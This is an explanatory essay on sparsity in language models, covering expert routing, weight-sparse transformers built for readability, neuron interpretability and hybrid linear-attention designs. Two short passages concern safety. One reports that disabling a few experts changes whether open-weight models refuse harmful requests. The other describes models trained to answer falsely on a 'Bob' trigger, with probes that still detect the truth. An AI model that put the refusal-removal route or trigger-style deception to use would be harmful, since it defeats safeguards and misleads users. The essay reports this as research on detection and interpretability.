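Skipping an expert works well on a GPU because the expert's weights are stored together in memory. In V4-Pro, the chip either reads each expert's roughly 33 megabytes in one stretch or doesn't read them at all. The experts that run are ordinary dense matrices.

Scattered zeros are much harder to exploit. A GPU fetches memory in pieces of at least 32 bytes, which hold 32 weights at 8 bits each. If 90% of a matrix's weights are zero, at random positions, only 3% of these pieces contain only zeros (0.9^32 ≈ 0.03), so the chip still reads 97% of the matrix. Software can store just the nonzero weights and their positions, but the positions take up space, and the arithmetic units are built for full rectangular blocks, so gathering scattered weights can take longer than multiplying by the zeros. NVIDIA's chips support one fixed pattern, two zeros in every four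 weights, which at best halves the arithmetic.

Blocks can also be too small. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey in Chinese, reports that moving weights, multiplying small matrices and finding the right experts still limit the industrial use of designs with millions of tiny experts, though these designs look good in theory.

Activation sparsity lies between the two. For any given token, many neurons output zero or nearly zero, and skipping one means skipping a few thousand weights, which can be stored together in memory. But the software has to identify which neurons to skip before it reads their weights. Deja Vu, a system from Liu and colleagues (2023), used small networks to predict which neurons and attention heads a token would need. With a dense model of 175 billion weights, it generated text more than twice as fast as NVIDIA's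 software at the time. The gain shrinks in large batches because different requests need different neurons. Many recent models also replace ReLU with smoother functions whose outputs are rarely exactly zero, so the software has to drop small values, which introduces some error.

Developers can also remove neurons permanently. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this to six MoE models in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*. Keeping three quarters of the neurons preserved 91 to 98% of the original performance. Keeping half reduced memory use by 36 to 43% and sped up prefill by 17 to 39%.

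### Are experts easier to read?

An MoE model should, in theory, have less superposition than a dense one, because two concepts interfere only if they share neurons that run at the same time, and routing can send them to different experts. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this in toy networks that compressed 100 features and then reconstructed them. The dense network had 20 dimensions, and the MoE versions divided the same number among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The number of features packed into each dimension was highest in the dense network and fell as the number of experts rose. The dense network also reconstructed its input somewhat better, although the gap narrowed with more experts.

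Herbst and colleagues looked for the same effect in 12 real language models. For each of 58 concepts, such as parts of speech or features of LaTeX code, they trained probes that could use only 1 to 64 neurons. In the MoE models, a single neuron was often nearly enough, while the dense models usually needed more. Models that ran a smaller share of their experts had cleaner neurons. The most useful comparison is between OLMoE-1B-7B and the dense OLMo-7B, because both have about 7 billion weights in total. OLMoE did better even though it uses only a seventh as many weights per token.

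I think the method favors MoE models, though. The researchers took the best expert in the best layer for each concept, so an MoE model had many more chances to produce a good result by luck. They also tested each expert only on tokens the router sent it. If the router has already separated code from prose, a neuron in that expert has less to distinguish than one in a dense model. The toy experiments point in the same direction without these advantages, so the effect is probably real, but it may be smaller than the scores suggest.

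Researchers disagree more about whether a whole expert has one job. Herbst and colleagues gave a language model the 20 passages in which an expert contributed most to the residual stream and asked it for a one-sentence description. Many of the descriptions were very specific. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX, and an expert in Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to text about the administrative geography of Iran. A second model then used each description to pick out the expert's passages from a mixed set. Most experts scored above 0.8 on F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls if the model misses passages or picks wrong ones.

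The researchers also tested 30 experts on new sentences. For example, if an expert's description implied that it should promote "room" after "the elephant in the", they checked how much the expert contributed to that word. The tested expert usually ranked among the top eight in its layer. On sentences written for other experts, the router left it out 80% of the time.

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) found much less order in what experts respond to. It used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predicted when each expert would run, then grouped the features by meaning. If an expert covered one topic, its features would fall into one group. Each expert's features fell into 11.3 groups on average in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, where random assignment would give about 16.6. One expert responded both to C/C++ preprocessor directives and to herbs and spices.

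The researchers suggest two reasons for this. Topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering. Load balancing may also lead the router to split a topic among experts, because a small training batch contains few topics but its tokens must be spread across all the experts.

When Lasy and colleagues tested the description method of Herbst and colleagues, it scored only 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. Lasy and colleagues' own method, which describes an expert through its autoencoder features, scored 0.49 and 0.60. But the two groups used different tests. Herbst and colleagues used an expert's strongest passages and made half of the test cases positive, so answering "yes" every time would have scored 0.67. Lasy and colleagues sampled more widely and made 15% positive, which lowers that baseline to 0.26. A description like "Spanish text" can be accurate for an expert's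 strongest responses and still miss most of what the expert does.

Zhou and colleagues explain how both findings can hold. In each of their six models, they ranked neurons by their contribution on text from a given domain, such as medicine or code, and took the top 6.25%. Two samples from the same domain shared 58 to 74% of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15 to 24%. Domain-specific neurons were concentrated in 13 to 23% of the experts, but those experts also served other domains. So the neurons are specialized, but the division into experts matches that specialization only loosely.

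Removing an expert is therefore a crude way to remove a capability. It can still work, which is a safety problem for models with public weights. Lasy and colleagues cite work in which disabling a small set of experts reliably changed whether a model refused requests on safety grounds.

The experts' combined output to the residual stream may be harder to read than a dense layer's output. In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) trained small 19-layer models that used about the same amount of arithmetic per token. A language model described each entry of a layer's output from passages where that entry was large, and the researchers scored how well the description fitted that entry, and no other, on new passages. The dense model scored 0.375 and the standard MoE model 0.268. In the MoE model, the outputs of 38 tiny experts were summed in the same 768 entries, so having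 easily read neurons inside the experts would not have made the sum easy to read.

The researchers then changed the design so that each expert could write to only one entry. The score rose to 0.523, slightly above the 0.489 that a sparse autoencoder reached on the dense model. But this readable version lost most of the benefit of using experts. It reduced the prediction error only from 2.45 to 2.42, while a standard MoE reduced it to 2.22.

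### Routing as an extra signal

Unlike a dense model, an MoE model produces a record of which experts ran for each token in each layer, and with what weights. *Routes of Reasoning* (2026) calls this record the routing trace and uses it to identify reasoning behaviors.

The routing trace takes little storage. Recording which 6 of 384 experts a layer uses takes about 42 bits. In V4-Pro's first three layers, a fixed formula picks the experts from the token's identity alone, so only the choices in the other 58 layers reflect the context. Those choices fit in about 300 bytes per token. Storing one 7,168-number vector per layer at 16 bits per number would take 870 kilobytes per token, almost 3,000 times as much, so a company could log the routing of every conversation far more easily than the activations.

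The router computes its scores from the token's vector, so the trace can't contain more information about the token than that vector does. Unlike a probe, the trace shows what the model used, since an expert that ran did contribute to the output. But it leaves out anything that doesn't affect the choice of experts.

Interpreting the trace also requires labeled examples. Zhou and colleagues found that the experts with the most neurons tied to a domain received a share of that domain's tokens 4 to 26 percentage points higher than their share of other domains' tokens. This difference is a useful statistical signal but weak evidence about any one token. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that routing follows the geometry of the model's internal vectors, which may not match human categories unless the model is trained to make it match.

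### What the tools have to add

Sparse autoencoders that read the residual stream need the least change for MoE models. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) released them for every layer of two Qwen MoE models, with 30 and 35 billion weights. The dense models got dictionaries 16 times as long as the activation vector, and the MoE models also got versions 64 times as long to capture finer features. The MoE autoencoders were trained on base models, before the later training that turns them into assistants. They may still be useful after that training. Zhou and colleagues found that the ranking of neurons by importance barely changed between its stages, with correlations above 0.99, though a neuron could keep its rank and change its meaning.

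An autoencoder on the residual stream doesn't reveal which expert produced a feature. Bistras and Johnson (2026), in *The Router Already Knows*, gave each of the 128 experts in one layer of Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B its own dictionary of 512 features, and used a dictionary only when its expert ran. After 10 million tokens of training, the dictionaries explained 51.8% of the variance in the experts' outputs. A layout with the same number of features but no information about which expert had run explained 48.1%. When the researchers shuffled the pairing of experts and dictionaries, the explained variance fell to 38.7%.

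Some of the gain is geometric, because each expert can write into at most a quarter of the available dimensions, so naming the expert narrows down the answer. The researchers did not test whether people could understand the features, and training took about 10% longer than for the layout with an equal number of features. Data is also a problem, because if only 1 or 2% of tokens reach an expert, as in V4-Pro, its dictionary needs 64 times as much text to get the same number of examples.

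*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that circuit tracing freezes attention patterns and other nonlinear steps at the values they had on one prompt, which makes the rest of the model approximately linear around that prompt. If researchers freeze the routing too, the resulting graph shows what the selected experts contributed but not why the router selected them. The graph also misses sudden switches between experts. For example, if the router selects six experts and the sixth-ranked scores 1.00 while the seventh scores 0.99, a change of 0.02 can swap them and replace one expert's entire output with another's, but the graph predicts almost no effect.

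A complete graph also needs nodes for the routing decisions. The routing scores are linear in the router's input, so researchers can take the difference in score between an expert that ran and the highest-scoring expert that didn't, and split it into contributions from earlier features. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) cites methods that already trace routing back to earlier components in this way. This is harder in V4-Pro, which replaces the single residual stream with four parallel ones and mixes them between layers, so researchers would also have to follow each contribution through the mixing.

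Activation patching needs a similar precaution. Copying one activation into another run may cause later layers to switch experts, and the change in output then combines the effect of the new value with the effect of the switch. Researchers can separate the two by repeating the run with the original routing fixed. Tiny rounding differences can also swap two nearly tied experts, so exact repetition matters more than in a dense model. DeepSeek has written software for V4 that gives bit-for-bit identical results regardless of how inputs are batched, which removes this source of error.

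## OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, built to be readable

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which almost every individual weight is zero, a much more extreme kind of sparsity than mixture-of-experts models use. In the sparsest, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The researchers accepted a large loss of efficiency to get models that people could understand.

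OpenAI's reasoning starts from superposition. A neuron in a dense transformer reads from and writes to every entry of the residual stream, so training can spread one concept over many neurons without penalty. If each neuron has only a handful of connections, there is less room for this, and training should tend to give each concept its own neuron and link that neuron only to the few others that use it.

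### Training with few connections

The models follow the design of GPT-2, an OpenAI transformer from 2019, and most have eight layers. OpenAI trained them on Python code written by its larger models. Training begins with dense matrices. After each update, the training program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The number it keeps falls gradually over the first half of training. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again, because each update still computes a change for every weight.

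The researchers also imposed mild activation sparsity, keeping only the largest quarter of the activations at each of many points in the network. They deliberately left one part dense, a table of how strongly each token predicts the next, because people can read it directly and the sparse connections then don't have to memorize common pairs.

### Cutting a model down to one task

To measure how readable the models were, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks, each with two possible answers. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, because the code that should follow depends on the type.

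For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. They put a switch on every neuron, every entry of the queries, keys and values, and every point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. When a switch is off, its component always outputs its average over the training text. An optimizer turned off as many components as it could while keeping the loss on the task at 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The researchers then counted the connections between the remaining components, taking fewer connections to mean a more readable circuit.

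Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in dense models that predicted Python equally well. When the researchers turned off only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed, so the model depended on it.

Replacing a component with its average value is a fairly lenient test. A stricter test would replace it with values from other, randomly chosen texts, and Gao and colleagues say their circuits don't fully meet that standard. But averaging can detect some things that activation patching misses. In the set-or-string task, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so copying activations between them can't reveal the part of the circuit that tracks the name.

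### How the model closes a quotation mark

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 components and 9 connections. After code such as `print("hello`, the model has to choose between a double and a single quotation mark.

1. In the first feed-forward layer, two neurons respond to the opening mark. One is positive for both kinds of mark, so it detects that a string has begun. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
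2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as a key and the second's as a value.
3. At the last token, the head's query is a positive constant. The head therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type, which raises the probability of the matching closing mark.

The attention formula from the first section shows why this works. Suppose the query is 1, and the key is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at 20 other tokens. Suppose also that the value is +1 for a double mark, −1 for a single one and 0 elsewhere. The opening mark then gets exp(5) / (exp(5) + 20), or 88%, of the attention, so the head outputs +0.88 after a double mark and −0.88 after a single one.

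The two neurons and the head's key and value have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 in the circuit. Gao and colleagues think someone could therefore work out this mechanism from the weights alone, without examples of the task.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the text so far, and chooses two if the average is high. The researchers realized that a long list should dilute the average and cause mistakes. The complete model did make these mistakes, as did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than the pruning results because the explanation predicted a failure on inputs outside the original task.

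The bracket circuit is also much harder to isolate. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. In the more complex circuits, some components still take part in several concepts. Each of the three circuits the researchers studied by hand took about a day's work after the pruning program had finished.

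### The price of readability

In a model of a given size, making the weights sparser shrinks the circuits but worsens predictions. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both predictions and readability, because training can put each connection in more places. However, the researchers have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. DeepSeek's V4-Pro uses roughly a thousand times as many weights for each token.

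Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use. The main reason is that GPUs handle scattered zeros inefficiently. On an H100, the units that multiply whole blocks can do about 989 trillion operations a second, while the general-purpose units, which can pick out single weights, can do about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues found that the general-purpose units were faster overall only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero. Training also takes extra computation and memory, because the program must compute updates and store running averages even for weights that are currently zero.

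Different hardware could reduce the penalty, but Gao and colleagues argue that no real chip could skip zeros as efficiently as existing chips multiply dense matrices. A chip that skipped every zero with no overhead would cut the arithmetic in the sparsest models by a factor of 1,000, enough to cancel even the top of that range. A real chip would need wiring that could send any weight to any arithmetic unit, which would take up space that a dense chip uses for computing. When only 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, recording the position of each nonzero weight would also take about 11 bits, more than storing the weight itself at 8 bits.

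Pressure to save energy therefore favors mixture-of-experts models over weight-sparse ones. A company would choose scattered weight sparsity only to make the resulting model easier to understand, which is the purpose given in OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025). The two kinds of sparsity could be combined, though, and Gao and colleagues suggest trying experts with sparse weights.

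### Using a sparse model to explain a dense one

A lab could also keep its efficient dense model and train a sparse one only to study it. Gao and colleagues tried this with a four-layer dense model. They connected it to a sparse model through "bridges", small networks that translate the activations of one model into those of the other before each attention and feed-forward part. They trained for accurate translation and for matching the dense model's predictions when a run started in one model and finished in the other.

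The researchers then gave the models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. In the sparse model, they found the channel that stores the type of mark, changed it to the value for a single mark, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

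These are preliminary results from tiny models. Gao and colleagues don't expect to interpret a whole frontier model this way, because training its sparse counterpart would take too much compute. They propose training one on a narrow range of text instead, such as examples of deception or refusal. The lab would then use the extra compute for a research tool, and its users would still get the dense model.

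### What single weights do

A circuit shows what a connection does in one task, but the same connection may do something else in other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) looked for descriptions that hold across all of a model's text. They set one feed-forward weight to zero, found the places where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for those places. In one sparse model, for example, a weight mattered mainly near words about speech, such as "called" and "shouted".

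To pass, a rule had to cover no more than half the text. Restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else had to undo at most 25%. The researchers repeated the test on ten new samples of text and counted only the weights that passed reliably on average.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15% |
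| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same architecture and were trained on the same collection of simple stories. With weight sparsity, the share of weights that passed rose about sixfold. Most nonzero weights still failed, partly because many have too little effect to measure. About a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights passed.

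### Are ordinary neurons readable already?

Gao and colleagues assumed that neurons in dense models respond in ways people can't predict. Several researchers now think this is mostly wrong. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits made of ordinary feed-forward neurons can be as sparse as those made of sparse autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behavior on a grammar task.

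In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, went further in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a dense model, about 90% of these half-neurons had one main function, another 7% had two related ones, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

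Better tools account for part of the change. One neuron that responds to the *Titanic* seemed to do several unrelated things, but in many of those cases it was predicting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it analyzed only the preceding text. Cammarata also argues that neurons pick up new meanings by extending old ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

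Cammarata's most controlled evidence comes from InceptionV1, an older image-recognition network. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. After the network was retrained with newer architectural features but the same size and data, 99 to 100% were. If the network had been mixing concepts because it had too few neurons, retraining it at the same size shouldn't have helped.

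The 90% figure for language models is less reliable because it depends on what counts as one job. The *Titanic* neuron also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which a strict judge might count as separate jobs. Cammarata acknowledges this and treats the number as a rough guide.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, reports tests that rely less on such judgments. The tests used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of activations in its experts raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of neurons, and a second model used them to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage. It was right 95% of the time, although the comparison passages were random text, which is easier to tell apart than text on a similar subject. Tigges and colleagues accept that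 some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the zeroing test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that each token needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, because the largest model has so many more. Even if every one of them had a clear label, nobody could read 286,000 labels to understand one token. Researchers would still have to find the few that matter for a particular question, as Arora and colleagues did for grammar.

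The reply also found that in two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. The same problem affects the comparison by Herbst and colleagues in the previous section. Inneratom-ai has not yet checked whether this problem applies to the model Goodfire tested.

### What a neuron writes

Most earlier studies examined what makes a neuron fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship program, examines what a neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are otherwise unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model toward the word "John".

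To translate a neuron's output into words, Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens, a method from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues' *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The J-lens estimates how later layers would transform a vector, then applies the model's own final step for choosing words. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for related concepts.

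The 1% figure is only as reliable as the J-lens. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, predicts that the method will miss important things and produce many false positives. Even a clear output can fail to answer the important question. For example, someone who sees the "John" neuron fire knows which word the model is about to favor, but not whether the subject is the Bible or password cracking.

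Neurons are already good enough for some safety work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labeled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods.

### Readable neurons, tangled connections

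Superposition may still occur in the residual stream even if neurons are mostly free of it. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that there is much more need to compress information in the stream than in the neurons. In V4-Pro, for example, the experts in each layer have about 1.2 million neurons in total, which all write to vectors of 7,168 numbers. If Linsefors is right, researchers could read neurons directly, and sparse autoencoders would remain useful for reading the stream.

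Weight-sparse models also have connections that are easier to trace, an advantage that remains even if other models' neurons are readable. A neuron in one of V4-Pro's experts has 21,504 weights, and knowing what the neuron does gives little indication of which of those connections matter. In the dense models that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested, almost no single weight had a reliable description, though those models were small and nobody has shown the same for a model like Qwen3-32B.

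If Cammarata is right, ordinary transformers are easier to interpret than Gao and colleagues assumed. A lab then has less reason to use weight sparsity, and would lose more interpretability by switching to a design whose internal units are harder to read. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that outsiders don't know whether Goodfire's findings apply to AI labs' private architectures, but expects at least some of the findings to carry over, perhaps until fully recurrent models become the norm.

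## Hybrid models that replace attention with a running memory

Linear attention gives a model a persistent internal state, one of the brain's energy-saving features. It replaces the growing KV cache with a fixed-size matrix that the model updates after each token. Several of the largest open models now use linear attention or a closely related method in place of most of their standard attention layers.

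### The cost of a long input

The 70-billion-weight model in the first section's example stores 0.16 megabytes for each past token. For a million past tokens, that comes to 164 gigabytes, and reading it takes about 15 joules for every new token. That is more than twice the energy of reading the weights when serving a single request, and batching doesn't reduce it.

The computation needed for prefill grows even faster. The chip compares every token's query with every earlier key, so doubling the input quadruples the number of comparisons. A million-token input requires about 500 billion comparisons in each attention head.

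### Folding the past into one matrix

The exponential in the attention formula forces a model to keep every key separate. Without it, and without the division that makes the weights add up to 1, the output for token t would be

o_t = Σ_s (q_t · k_s) v_s = q_t (Σ_s k_sᵀ v_s)

Here q, k and v are rows of numbers, and kᵀv is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is k_i × v_j. The sum on the right doesn't involve the query, so the program can add to it as each token arrives and then discard the key and value. Pan and colleagues write this as an update and a readout:

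S_t = S_{t−1} + k_tᵀ v_t

o_t = q_t S_t

Suppose a model stores the value (2, 1) under the key (1, 0), and the value (0, 3) under the key (0, 1). The memory matrix S then has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), and querying with either key returns the right value. If the second key is instead (0.6, 0.8), it overlaps with the first, and S has the rows (2, 2.8) and (0, 2.4). Querying with the first key now returns (2, 2.8) instead of (2, 1), because 0.6 times the second value has been added to the first.

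An ordinary attention layer can separate these keys by using a larger query. With (10, 0), the two scores are 10 and 6, the exponential gives the first token 98% of the weight, and the answer is (1.96, 1.04). In linear attention, a larger query scales the right answer and the leak equally. Long inputs make overlap unavoidable because the number of keys that can be at right angles to one another is limited by the number of dimensions. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, each head's state in Kimi K3 is a 128 × 128 matrix, so at most 128 keys can be at right angles.

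Newer designs limit the damage by erasing before they write. Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, gives the rule for Gated DeltaNet, which Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models use. In the notation above it is

S_t = α_t (I − β_t k_tᵀ k_t) S_{t−1} + β_t k_tᵀ v_t

where I is the identity matrix. The factor α_t, between 0 and 1, makes old contents fade, and β_t sets how far the new value replaces whatever the state already returned for that key. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), the version in Moonshot's models, has a separate fading factor for each row of the state, as *Stuck on "A"* (2026) describes. With both factors at 1, the example with overlapping keys comes out like this:

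| | Stored value | Simple rule returns | Erasing rule returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| First key | (2, 1) | (2, 2.8) | (1.28, 2.44) |
| Second key | (0, 3) | (1.2, 3.6) | (0, 3) |

The newer memory is now exact, but the older one is almost as wrong as before.

### Memory at a million tokens

Kimi K3 has 69 KDA layers and 24 attention layers, which store their keys and values in compressed form. SGLang, a software project for running language models, puts the model's cache at 27 kilobytes per token, plus a fixed 54 megabytes per request on each GPU for the KDA states. If all 93 layers used attention, the cache would take 105 kilobytes per token. The last row of the table scales the 54-megabyte figure to a model in which all 93 layers use KDA.

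| Memory for one request, per GPU | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in every layer | 0.11 GB | 1.05 GB | 105 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 0.08 GB | 0.32 GB | 27 GB |
| KDA in every layer | 0.07 GB | 0.07 GB | 0.07 GB |

At the H100's energy per bit, reading 105 gigabytes takes 9.8 joules per new token, and reading 27 gigabytes takes 2.5 joules. With 10,000 tokens of history, the saving is less than 0.1 joules per token. Linear attention therefore saves a lot of energy in an agent's long session but little in a short chat. It is also one of the few brain-like features whose benefit to a data center grows with batch size, because the cache is the part of memory traffic that requests in a batch can't share.

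### State-space models, and why designers mix layers

Mamba, which Gu and Dao introduced in 2023, is a state-space model, a type of model engineers had long used to describe systems whose next state depends on the current state and a new input. Its successor, Mamba-2, uses nearly the same update as linear attention with fading, S_t = a_t S_{t−1} + k_tᵀ v_t, where the model computes a_t from the current token. Because each step is linear in the old state, a chip can combine many steps in parallel during training, which was not possible with most older recurrent networks.

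A model made only of such layers is poor at looking up exact details. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that linear layers retrieved facts from their input less reliably than transformers did. It says linear models still have to pass tests with inputs of only about 4,000 tokens, and calls this a concrete reason to keep some attention. *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling* (2025) describes hybrids as better than pure state-space models at recall and better than attention-only models at predicting long texts. A few attention layers restore much of the lost recall, but they bring back a cache that grows with the input.

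### Who uses them

Moonshot's previous flagship, Kimi K2.5, used attention in all 61 layers, according to LMSYS (2026). The company first tested KDA in a smaller hybrid model. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2025) reported that it outperformed full attention in matched comparisons on short inputs, long inputs and reinforcement learning. The layer counts below come from LMSYS, *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), and two studies of how hybrids retrieve facts, *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) and *The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026).

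| Model | Developer | Running-memory layers | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Linear | Moonshot | 20 | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 69 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Alibaba | 48 | 16 |
| Nemotron-H | NVIDIA | 24 | 4 |
| Granite 4.0-H | IBM | 36 | 4 |

The measured speed-ups are large but hard to attribute to the running memory alone. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that Kimi Linear cut memory use by up to 75% and generated text up to six times as fast at a million tokens. *Qwen3-Next employs hybrid attention for long context inputs* reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Next ran more than ten times as fast on inputs over 32,000 tokens, but Qwen3-Next is also a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 3 billion of its 80 billion weights per token.

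*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that, with 8,000 input tokens and 64,000 output tokens, NVIDIA's hybrid produced 5.9 times as many tokens per second as GLM-5.1 and 4.8 times as many as Kimi K2.6. The hybrid has 55 billion active weights, compared with 40 billion for GLM-5.1 and 32 billion for Kimi K2.6, so its speed didn't come from doing less work per token in its other layers. It was only 1.6 times as fast as Qwen3.5, another hybrid. However, NVIDIA ran its own model on its own software and the others on a different program, which may account for some of the difference. If the chips drew similar power in every test, the hybrid used less energy per token by about the same factors.

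### Why MiniMax went back

MiniMax, another Chinese lab, had built two hybrids before it released M2 in October 2025 with full attention in all 62 layers. Haohai Sun, who led the model's pre-training, explained the decision in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*

The main problem was quality. MiniMax's small hybrids had matched full-attention models on the benchmarks of the time, but a larger one was clearly worse at reasoning that chains several facts together. The team wrote new tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up. Sun did not know whether those tests would predict real performance at a larger scale, or what other weaknesses the tests missed.

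The software was also immature. In theory, linear attention takes less compute than full attention starting at a few thousand tokens, but it is more sensitive to rounding, so operators can't store its state as compactly. It also complicates prefix caching, in which an operator reuses stored work when two requests begin with the same text. With an ordinary cache, the program can reuse every entry up to the point where the texts diverge. A running state mixes all the text it has processed together, so the program can reuse it only if it saved a copy at or before that point. Sun thought these problems looked solvable.

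Moonshot has since solved at least one of these problems. In *Kimi K3*, the company says it wrote a new form of prefix caching for KDA and that its service reuses cached work for over 90% of coding input. K3's results also weaken the objection about quality. On Moonshot's own tests in July 2026, the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but beat the other models tested. A full-attention model of the same size might still have done better.

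MiniMax moved from full attention to sparse attention in M3, rather than returning to a running memory. Sparse attention keeps every past key and value but reads only a selection of them for each token. *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026) reports speed-ups of 9.7 times for prefill and 15.6 times for decode at a million tokens. The method uses less energy to read the cache but needs as much memory to hold it. It is also a smaller change for interpretability than a running memory, because researchers can still list which tokens each layer read.

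### Tools that transfer

Hybrid models still have layers, activations and a residual stream, and they still write their reasoning as text. Chain-of-thought monitors therefore work on them unchanged, and tools that read the residual stream need only small changes.

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) made the first broad test of whether interpretability methods for transformers also work on Mamba and RWKV, another recurrent design. In one experiment, they trained models to answer wrongly whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then trained probes only on prompts with "Alice", where the models answered correctly. On harder questions with "Bob", a standard linear probe still picked out the true answers, scoring 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on a comparable transformer, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Steering also worked, though its effects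 were often somewhat weaker than in transformers.

The researchers also steered the recurrent state directly. They subtracted the state after "Write in English" from the state after "Use French" and added half the difference once, just before the reply. RWKV then wrote its story in French. In an ordinary transformer, researchers usually add a steering vector at every token.

Their models had at most 7 billion weights and no attention, and the researchers did not try circuit analysis. Kimi K3 also changes the residual stream itself. Each layer controls how much it takes from earlier layers instead of receiving their plain sum, so circuit tracing has to account for this weighting as well.

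### Where a hybrid keeps what it needs

Circuit analysis has since worked on hybrids, and it shows why attention maps are no longer enough to explain a model's answer. Zeng and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B a list of eight pairs, such as "cherry=steel" and "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one word. One attention layer put 83% of its attention on the right entry. The researchers then replaced the output of the three linear layers just before it with those layers' output from a prompt that asked about a different word. The model answered the other question in 99% of cases. Copying only the recurrent states had the same effect.

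So the running memory held the information about what to look up, and attention retrieved the matching entry. An attention map shows which entry the model read, but not how the model determined what to look up.

The same experiments show that a standard test can easily mislead. When the researchers removed the three linear layers' output instead of replacing it, accuracy stayed at 100%, because later layers recovered the answer. Transplanting any single layer's output had no effect. In the 27-billion-weight model, transplanting a single block of layers could not redirect the answer, so the researchers had to transplant several blocks together.

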